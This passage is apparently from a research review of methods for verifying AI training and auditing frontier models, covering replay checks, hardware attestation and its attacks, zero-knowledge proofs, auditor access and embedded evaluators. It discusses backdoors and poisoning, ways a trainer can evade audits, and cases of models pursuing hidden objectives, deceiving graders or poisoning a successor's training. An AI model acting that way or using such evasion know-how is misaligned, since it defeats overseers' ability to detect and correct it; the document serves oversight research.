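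Replay accounted for most of the detections. The statistical test could not distinguish the skipped runs from honest ones, because their statistics came from real training. If a tenth of the segments are false and the verifier replays ten, a cheat should escape detection with probability at most $(1-0.1)^{10}$, or about 35%. The measured escape rates were 31% to 49%. The highest rate came from an image network and was mostly due to chance in the random draws, but one run escaped because the tolerance was loose. Differences between honest replays on that network had raised the tolerance to as much as 84% of the distance a segment moved. Replaying 29 segments would catch runs with a tenth of their segments false about 95% of the time, and would take only a few seconds on these small models.

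The protocol would catch a trainer who tampers with a single segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, only 1.5% to 12% of the time. It also lacks the link that the sketches provide in *Training Witnesses*, because as described it doesn't require the segments to join up or to end at the submitted model. A scientist could therefore submit the record of one run and the weights of another. The designers propose comparing the hashes at the ends of neighbouring segments, but they did not implement this. They also did not test the protocol against forgers who design their records to survive replay, such as Zhang and colleagues' attacker.

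Checking a run takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. *SciCheck* is therefore more useful as a study of what each kind of check can detect than as a method for large models.

### A truthful record of poisoned training

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 poisoned web pages and a company's crawler collects them. The company doesn't notice. It commits to the dataset, trains exactly as declared and keeps an accurate record of every step.

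This run passes every check in this section. A replay uses the same poisoned pages and reaches the same weights. Both of OVIG's gradients come from the same poisoned batch, so they agree. *SciCheck* caught wrong labels in its tests because the blueprint specified the correct ones, but here the blueprint would specify the poisoned dataset. *Training Witnesses* would record accurate fingerprints of the poisoned documents. In the detection formula, $k$ is zero, so the chance of detection is zero even if the verifier replays the whole run.

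Declared code causes the same problem, because a replay that used Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss function would recreate the poisoned examples. *Training Witnesses* checks that one update program ran throughout, but the verifier doesn't have to see the program. The system measures the program's size to stop a trainer from hiding a large dataset inside it, but a few lines of malicious loss code would probably fit within any reasonable limit. Someone therefore has to read the code as well as replay the run.

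The starting weights are another gap. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier can inspect them, but guarantee nothing about their contents. If a company fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor, an accurate record of the fine-tuning won't reveal it.

A record that matches a thorough replay still helps investigators when a model misbehaves. They can concentrate on the data, the code and the starting weights. They also know they are examining the dataset the model trained on, which Shan and colleagues' tracing tool requires.

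### What the verifier has to see

In proof-of-learning, the verifier receives checkpoints from throughout the run and every example used in the replayed segments. The trainer can encrypt the record so that only the verifier can read it, but encryption doesn't help if the verifier leaks the record or an intruder breaks into the verifier's computer. The intruder would then get the model at several stages of training, as well as the data.

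Replaying a small part of the run can reveal most of the dataset. If the verifier replays a fraction $r$ of each epoch and the run has $E$ epochs, they can expect to see a share of the data equal to

$$1-(1-r)^E$$

A verifier who replays 2% of the steps in each of 100 epochs sees about 87% of the training data. For a language model that trains on most documents only once, replaying 2% of the steps reveals about 2% of the data. The trainer can deposit only hashes of the examples and keep the examples themselves private until the verifier asks for them.

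OVIG makes the dataset and the starting model public. Su and colleagues acknowledge that OVIG provides no data privacy during an audit, so it would be hard for a hospital to use it for patient records. In *SciCheck*, the second scientist needs enough data to train a reference model. In the main experiments, this was 30% of the scientist's training data.

The method in *Training Witnesses* reveals the least, because the verifier needs only the starting weights, the finished model and the record, not the training data or intermediate checkpoints. But the record contains a fingerprint of every short passage in the training data, so people can check whether a given text was in it. A researcher can use this to confirm that the data did not include a benchmark's questions.

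Anyone who can read the record can use it to test guesses about private documents, as with any unsalted hash. A match would be far stronger evidence that a document was in the training data than an ordinary membership inference attack provides. A secret salt would stop strangers from testing guesses, but it would also stop them from checking the trainer's claims, so the trainer would have to share the salt with an auditor.

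## Auditing without handing over the data or the weights

A verifier who replays part of a training run usually gets the data and checkpoints for that part. Some developers can't share either, because the data is confidential or the weights are worth stealing.

Suppose a publisher suspects that a company trained a model on one of its novels. The company denies it and has deposited a commitment to its training dataset. To confirm the denial, an auditor has to establish that the novel isn't in the committed dataset and that the company trained the model only on that dataset. Checking the dataset alone would prove little, because the company could have trained on a different one.

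The company could run the check on protected hardware, prove the result mathematically, or compute it jointly with the auditor. In each case, the auditor should learn the result without seeing the data or the weights.

### Training inside protected hardware

Trusted execution environments, the protected processor areas that Atlas relies on, can also support an audit. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, use one to let a company prove chosen facts about its data and models to outsiders. Applied to the novel, attestation would work like this:

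1. The company and the auditor agree on a training program, and each computes its hash.
2. The company starts the program in the protected area, and the processor hashes the program as it loads.
3. The program reads the dataset into protected memory and hashes it on the way in. Doing both at once stops the company from swapping the files between the check and the training.
4. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
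5. The processor signs a report that ties together the hashes of the program, the dataset, the settings and the model. It uses a key that the company shouldn't be able to extract.
6. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the program's hash against the agreed one.

This shows which dataset produced the model. A second program then searches the dataset for the novel and produces a signed report of the result. Both reports contain the dataset's hash, so the auditor can tell that they describe the same data. Duddu and colleagues tested simpler properties, such as the shares of men and women in a dataset, but any property someone can express in Python would work.

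Across six training runs, hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to training time. The largest model, an image classifier with 14.7 million weights, took almost 11 hours to train and another 1.4 seconds to hash and sign. Checking the make-up of a dataset added between 0.36% and 2.05%. These figures are totals for whole runs, not for each step.

But the percentages don't include the overhead of moving training into the protected area, because the baseline was already running there. The experiments also ran on an ordinary processor. The 11-hour run used fewer than 12,000 small images, and a modern GPU would probably finish it in minutes.

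### Testing a model that neither side can copy

Auditors sometimes need to keep their tests secret too, because a company that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that protects both the model and the test. The company encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send the encrypted files to a protected area that holds the keys. The test runs there in a sandbox and produces one overall score. The hardware signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, and a public log stores the signed result. People who later use the model can get a signed statement that their answer came from the model that earned that score.

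The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. To fit it into memory, the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits. This version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on a GPU.

| Setting | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
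| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as the same number of tokens on a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is the ratio for an ordinary processor without protection. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could bring the extra cost down to about five times. But when they wrote, such GPUs couldn't yet share one protected job, and a large training run needs thousands of GPUs working together.

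This procedure examines a finished model, so it wouldn't settle the publisher's question. It could show how well the model completes sentences from the novel, but that is weaker evidence.

### Attacks on the hardware

An auditor who relies on attestation has to trust the hardware manufacturer. With Nitro, the manufacturer is Amazon, which also runs the machines. The signing key matters most, because anyone who extracts it can sign a report about a program that never ran. The Foreshadow attack extracted such keys from Intel processors in 2018. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of key extraction and leave its prevention to the manufacturers.

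Physical access to a server can let an attacker forge attestation reports. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to build, placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The researchers used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and could then forge reports. The attack requires both physical access to the server and administrator control of its software. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

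That response makes sense for a customer who rents a server and mainly fears hackers, but it is much less reassuring in an audit, because the company under audit often owns the servers and can open them whenever it likes. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out someone with physical access, but TEE.fail defeated that kind of protection on other manufacturers' chips. An auditor could ask the company to train the model in a data centre that it can't enter alone, but moving a large training run is expensive.

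Another option is to repeat an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that an auditor who trusts any one of them can accept the result. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking any one of the systems exposes the model and the test.

### Turning a training step into equations

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't need to trust a hardware manufacturer. The company trains the model on its own machines and produces a proof that the auditor can check on a laptop. The proof shows that some set of hidden numbers matches the company's commitments and satisfies a public list of equations.

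Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$. With the squared error as the loss, one training step is

$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = 2ex, \qquad w' = w - \eta g$$

Suppose the weight $w$ is 0.50, the input $x$ is 2, the target $y$ is 0.5 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01. Then the prediction $p$ is 1, the error $e$ is 0.5, the gradient $g$ is 2 and the new weight $w'$ is 0.48. If a company recorded 0.47 instead, the equation for $w'$ would not hold. A real model needs the same kinds of equation for every weight and every example.

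Checking the equations one by one would reveal the numbers and take as long as training. The company instead encodes the numbers in polynomials, arranged so that all the equations hold only if two polynomials are identical. It commits to them, and the auditor then compares the two at a random point. Different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false claim passes with probability at most

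$$\frac{d}{P}$$

where $P$ is the number of points the auditor can choose from. For a degree of one million and a $P$ of about $2^{255}$, that is less than 1 in $10^{70}$. Random masks stop the values at the chosen point from revealing the data.

### Rounding and curved functions

These proofs work with whole numbers, so the company has to multiply every value by a scale factor and round it. With a factor of 100, the weight 0.48 becomes 48. Multiplying two scaled values applies the factor twice, so the program has to divide by it once and round the result.

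A computer rounds a number in a single instruction, but a proof has to show that the rounding was correct. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use this equation to show that $b$ is $a/c$ rounded to the nearest whole number:

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

For example, 17 divided by 5 is 3.4, which rounds to 3. With $b = 3$, the equation gives $39 = 30 + r$, so $r$ is 9, which is within the permitted range of 0 to 9. If the company claimed 4, $r$ would have to be −1. To prove that $r$ is in range, the company shows that it appears in a table of permitted values. Every rounding therefore adds an equation and some table lookups.

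Always rounding down would be simpler, but training depends on many tiny updates, and rounding down distorts them. Correct rounding improved accuracy by up to 11% in the researchers' tests. Proving takes longer at greater precision because the tables have to be larger. For one training step on a single image, it took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of $2^{12}$ and 328 seconds with $2^{15}$.

Functions that involve exponentials or square roots cause further trouble, because sums and products can't express them exactly. One is softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Suppose the exponentials of two scores are 0.5 and 1, so the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, which sum to 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, which represent probabilities of 0 and 0.001. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues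 multiply each scaled exponential by the scale factor again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. They look up the exponentials in another table.

The choice of activation function in a network can more than double the time and space a proof takes. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports proofs that a small network's answers stay the same when its input changes slightly. With ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, a proof took 22.8 seconds and 3 MB. Replacing ReLU with the S-shaped sigmoid function raised this to 58.4 seconds and 8 MB. These proofs concern a finished network, but a proof of training has to handle the same functions and their gradients.

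### Proving that the novel was left out

ZkAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, comes closest to answering the publisher's question. The company first posts a commitment to every training example. A public source of randomness then sets the order of the data, so the company can't carry out an ordering attack. The company trains from random weights or from a public model, proves each step, and posts a commitment to the final weights.

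After that, anyone can propose an audit function, such as a search of the dataset for a copyrighted text. The company runs it on the committed data and returns the answer with a second proof. The auditor learns the answer, the model's architecture and the number of training examples, but none of the examples or weights.

The auditor has to trust standard cryptographic assumptions. One version of ZkAudit also needs shared starting values from a public ceremony, which are safe if at least one of the more than 75 parties that had taken part was honest. Another version needs no ceremony.

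Audits of small models are reasonably priced. The cheapest cost about $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Language models are much harder to audit, partly because they are larger and partly because training has to carry its state through a long series of steps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives this carried state as one reason training is substantially harder to prove than the use of a finished model.

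### What the proving times cover

Early work concentrated on much smaller models. In 2023, zkDL reduced the computation needed for a proof by exploiting the structure of neural networks. In 2024, Kaizen combined the proofs of successive training steps so that an auditor wouldn't have to check each one. Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one step of training an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 102 days.

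Newer systems target fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the company has fewer updates to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025), one such system, reports 122 to 249 seconds per step, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about two to four weeks.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) reports much lower figures. It describes proofs that a company started from a public model, drew its examples from a committed dataset and followed the declared settings. Proving each step took 16.8 seconds with a LoRA rank of 8 and 31.2 seconds with a rank of 16; the rank sets the number of added weights. Doubling the text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised the rank-8 time to 40 seconds. The rounding also made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2.2% at rank 8.

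The system merges the step proofs in pairs, then merges the results, until one proof covers the whole run. That final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. The company, however, still has to prove every step. Proving 10,000 steps one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take about 47 hours, although several machines could share the work.

These results need independent confirmation. The paper names neither the language model nor the proof software, so outsiders can't tell what size of model the times apply to. It also describes one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64, which makes 3,125 steps, but gives merging times for a pass of 10,000 steps. Its reference list gets the names of Kaizen's authors wrong, which lowers confidence in the rest of the paper.

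The largest models appear in work that proves how well a finished model performs, rather than how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test text, then proves how well the model predicts that text. The proof covers one pass through the model, with no gradients or updates, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

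| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One training step on one image | 328 s | 9 kB |
| Confidential-DPproof | Simple classifier, 41,000 weights | A whole run with differential privacy | 100 hours | None, because the auditor stays online |
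| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Unnamed language model, LoRA rank 8 | One fine-tuning step | 16.8 s | 220 kB (4.1 MB for the whole run) |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | One pass through a finished model | 41–59 s | 17–20 MB |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion weights | One pass through a finished model | 131 s | – |

The zkLLMPoT times are also estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the results. Softmax took 56–64% of the proving time on the four smaller models. The times leave out the commitment to the weights, which is needed only once and took another 138 to 206 seconds for those models.

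None of these results comes close to a proof of a large language model's full training. Su and colleagues, whose method relies on replay, consider current proof systems too resource-intensive for routine training of large models. That seems right for now, but proofs of fine-tuning may be feasible if other teams can reproduce the October 2025 figures.

### Computing jointly on split data

In secure multi-party computation, the company and the auditor carry out the check together, and each holds only random-looking pieces of the data. To split the number 7, the company might keep 62 and give the auditor 45. Neither piece reveals the number on its own, but together they add up to 107, and both sides have agreed to keep only the last two digits, which gives 7.

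The company and the auditor can add hidden numbers without communicating. Suppose 5 is split into 90 and 15, and 7 into 62 and 45, with the hundreds dropped from every sum. The company adds its pieces, 90 and 62, to get 52, and the auditor adds 15 and 45 to get 60. Adding these two results gives 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

Multiplication is harder because it mixes the company's pieces with the auditor's. One standard method prepares random numbers $u$ and $v$ and their product in advance, all of them split. To multiply hidden numbers $a$ and $b$, the two sides reveal only the differences $a-u$ and $b-v$, then use

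$$ab = (a-u)(b-v) + (a-u)\,v + (b-v)\,u + uv$$

The differences look random because nobody knows $u$ or $v$. But the two sides have to exchange messages to carry out the multiplications, and a single training step can involve billions of multiplications.

To check for the novel, the company would split its dataset and starting weights into pieces held by the two sides. Together, they would search the data and train the model without either side seeing the full dataset or weights. They would reveal only whether the novel was in the dataset and whether the trained model matched the released one. They would also have to check the pieces against the earlier commitment, because otherwise the company could supply a different dataset.

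The more efficient protocols assume that everyone follows the rules, which is a poor assumption when the auditor suspects the company of lying. Protocols that tolerate cheating send much more data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image network this way could require up to 5 petabytes of communication, costing $450,000 in cloud fees, or 9 cents per gigabyte. The estimate is rough, comes from the designers of a competing method, and was not measured in an actual audit. Still, it suggests that joint training is impractical even for small networks.

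Both sides also have to stay online throughout, and Duddu and colleagues note that the training would have to be repeated for each new verifier. By contrast, any number of auditors can check the same zero-knowledge proof.

Joint computation seems better suited to the first half of the publisher's question. Suppose an auditor has a confidential list of 500 stolen documents and wants to know whether any are in a company's dataset. The two sides could compare the list with the dataset without revealing either one. This would take far less work than training, but it wouldn't show that the company used that dataset.

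### How answers leak information

All three methods aim to hide everything except the answer, but answers can reveal a lot. An auditor who can ask any yes-or-no question about a dataset could work out a patient's income to the nearest dollar in 20 questions, if the income is no more than a million dollars. Each question would halve the range of possible values, and $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

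Even a single answer can be sensitive. One check that Liang and colleagues propose gives the auditor the model's loss on a chosen text, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model memorized it. This would be useful evidence for the novel, but if the text were a patient's medical record, the same check would be a membership inference attack, and the attacker would also get a proof that the loss is correct.

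In the procedure of Schnabl and colleagues, the company doesn't see the auditor's program, so a dishonest auditor could write one that hides information about the model in the score. Each score can hold only a limited amount of information. The weights of the model they tested take up about 32 billion bits, so an auditor who got 64 bits from each score would need 500 million tests to copy them. But one score would be enough to reveal whether the model had memorized a particular sentence. A regulator who approves the code in advance could check whether it hides information in the score.

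A company and an auditor can agree on the questions beforehand, limit their number and report a pass or fail instead of exact figures. They can also add noise to the answers, as in differential privacy. Each of these restrictions makes it harder to follow up on an unexpected result, so an auditor might reasonably ask to keep a few questions in reserve.

### Properties that nobody specified

A proof or attestation covers only the property that the audit function checks. If the function looks for the exact hash of a novel, a company can delete one comma, train on the altered copy and truthfully prove that the original was absent. A better function would look for long passages shared with the novel, though it might still miss a translation. This kind of search is fairly easy to program for protected hardware, but it adds a great many equations to a zero-knowledge proof.

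The starting model could already have been trained on the novel, just as it could already contain a backdoor. Akgül and colleagues' proof starts from a public model and doesn't cover that model's training data.

Labels are another weak point. Akgül and colleagues' method lets a company prove that it stayed within a quota for each category of data, such as a maximum number of medical examples. But the company supplies the labels as part of the committed dataset. If the company labels a medical record as general text, the proof remains valid.

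The same limit applies to code. Duddu and colleagues note that attesting a training run that uses differential privacy would confirm which program ran, but not that it was free of mistakes. These methods also don't detect poisoning by themselves, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list among ZkAudit's main limitations.

| | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|
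| What the auditor must trust | The manufacturer, its signing keys and the physical security of the machine | Cryptographic assumptions and, in some systems, a public setup | Cryptographic assumptions, plus the other side's honesty in the cheaper protocols |
| Cost | At most 0.32% for attestation, on top of running in the protected area; about 48 times the GPU price for testing a language model | From 16.8 seconds to about 15 minutes for each training step | Up to 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 for a small network (estimate) |
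| Largest model shown | 14.7 million weights for training; 8 billion for testing | 10.1 million weights for a full training step; 13 billion for one pass through a finished model | An eight-layer image network (estimate only) |
| What can still leak | The answers, and secrets that side-channel or physical attacks expose | The answers, the architecture and, in ZkAudit, the number of examples | The answers and the amount of data |

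## What access outside auditors get and how it is protected

Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware can't yet cover the full training of a large language model, so audits of the leading AI companies still depend on giving human auditors access. Auditors want to see more of the model and its training record, but companies worry about what the auditors might take away or publish.

### The case against black-box testing

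*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious faults. For example, if a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion sequences to try. An auditor with the weights can instead use gradients to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, or fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. An auditor with the training data can look for the poisoned documents. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that even an auditor with both can miss some backdoors.

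Anthropic tested the argument in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would favour, even when they were mistaken. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training. The researchers invented the mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in documents that they added to the training data. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and didn't find it.

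The result fits the argument, but it comes from one model and only one team with restricted access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The data may have helped a great deal, since it contained documents that described the planted mistakes. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, there would probably be no such documents.

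### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these resources can replace another. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. The next level gave it the raw scores or word probabilities behind the output, and further levels gave it the activations of hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

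They tried this on three tasks. The first row of the table gives the average error of the auditor's estimate, so lower is better. The other rows give the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Audit task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
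|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes |
| Detect when a developer returns the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer and by at most 0.01 with each further layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them |

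The fairness result makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and more outputs make the estimates of those averages more precise. An auditor measuring this gap should ask for a large query allowance before asking for activations.

In the lie-detection task, when the probe was tested on the kind of lie it had trained on, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. An auditor with only 100 transcripts but one hidden layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. For that kind of lie, a company could therefore share one layer and withhold the rest without lowering the auditor's score much. On other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind, seeing more layers made the probe worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had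 adapted too closely to its training examples.

The middle task matters most for an auditor who suspects the developer. When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Activations helped because they contain some information about the input that produced them. An auditor with the weights on their own machine could more simply run the input again and compare the answers.

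Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to weights, training data or logs, which they leave to later work. Their results support matching auditors' access to the question they are investigating, but don't show how much of a training record an auditor needs.

### What an auditor's access could reveal

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, support deeper access, but also set out how it helps someone copy a model. Word probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. At its last step, a language model turns a list $h$ of $d$ internal numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

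$$z = W h$$

The scores $z$ may number 100,000, but the model computes them from only $d$ internal numbers, usually a few thousand, so most of the scores can be calculated from the others. In a toy model with two internal numbers and four words, the last two scores might always be the sum and difference of the first two, giving lists such as (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 5, 7, −3). Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out that two numbers determine all four, so $d = 2$. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this pattern to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

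Gradients can reveal even more. If a model computes $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient of its output with respect to its input is $w$, so one gradient query reveals every weight. Deep networks are much harder to copy this way, but Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used activations and gradients to recover parameters, and they rate white-box access as the greatest security risk.

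Auditor access also creates risks besides copying. An auditor may receive a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and could use it to plan a cyberattack. Notes on how to get past the model's safety filters would help an attacker who stole them. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

The research institute RAND describes 38 ways to steal a model in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Each auditor with white-box access is one more such person. But RAND also recommends having outside experts attack a company's defences to test them.

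Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by auditors unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk with safeguards common in other industries. This judgement is reasonable, but it is based on practice in fields such as banking and medicine rather than on tests of those safeguards at AI companies.

### Access before the September 2026 pledges

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, such as reading internal documents or a model's chain of thought. Developers set the terms in confidential contracts. Evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

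Access to models widened during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire in writing. OpenAI didn't provide weights, training data or training logs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

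The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a company can control even after a serious incident. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, although the two sides had planned for two, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

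The investigators noticed the gaps, but others with less time might have missed them. If OpenAI had numbered the transcripts and deposited their hashes with an outside party as the agents worked, anyone could have checked whether the set was complete.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

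Apollo had already argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but a model that works against its developer could do damage much earlier, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports its concern about earlier damage, since it happened during internal testing.

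Anthropic was the first to grant employee-level access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

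On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, "based on what each evaluation needs". The table combines ITPro's account with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

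| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, during training, evaluation and internal use (six people, four months) |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, to help with debugging and alignment |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
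| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after the first stage of training (six weeks on site) |

Some outsiders can now see parts of a training run, which is a change from a year earlier. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the most detail. Apollo will see the results of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, along with the rewards and any available reasoning, and can query intermediate checkpoints. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it would make the company look bad.

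This is less access than an employee gets. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded, rightly on the published terms, that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

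The missing messages matter for a training audit too, because a conversation between two engineers might reveal a run that nobody logged. The announced assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. Checking that a training record is accurate would take different work, such as replaying parts of the run.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information,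 not approval over the full text of reports.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to deceive its graders after the developer changed a reward. Readers need to know about the change to judge the finding, but a competitor would also like to know how the developer sets its rewards.

The companies' current terms vary:

- At Anthropic, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval before they publish.
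- METR, in the highest tier, doesn't. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.
- At OpenAI, Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence that Apollo prints in support.

METR's terms are the best of these for readers, because if Anthropic removes a paragraph, METR can still tell them that it mattered. Apollo's terms could leave readers with a conclusion they have to take on trust, although they would know what Apollo couldn't examine.

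Evaluators can also face pressure when a developer has no veto, because those who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. METR and Redwood said that their Hugging Face report left out nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they had disclosed. But they also said that, when deciding how to draft and redact the report, they considered the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in.

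Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have significant other business with the company it assesses.

### Safeguards and the findings they may block

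An auditor who can read files only on the company's machines, in an on-site room without outside connections, can't easily copy a checkpoint but can still remember what they read. The room also limits them to the tools and computing power the company supplies, which would be the biggest problem for audits that need many queries. Any secret test questions they bring would pass through the company's machines, where staff could copy them.

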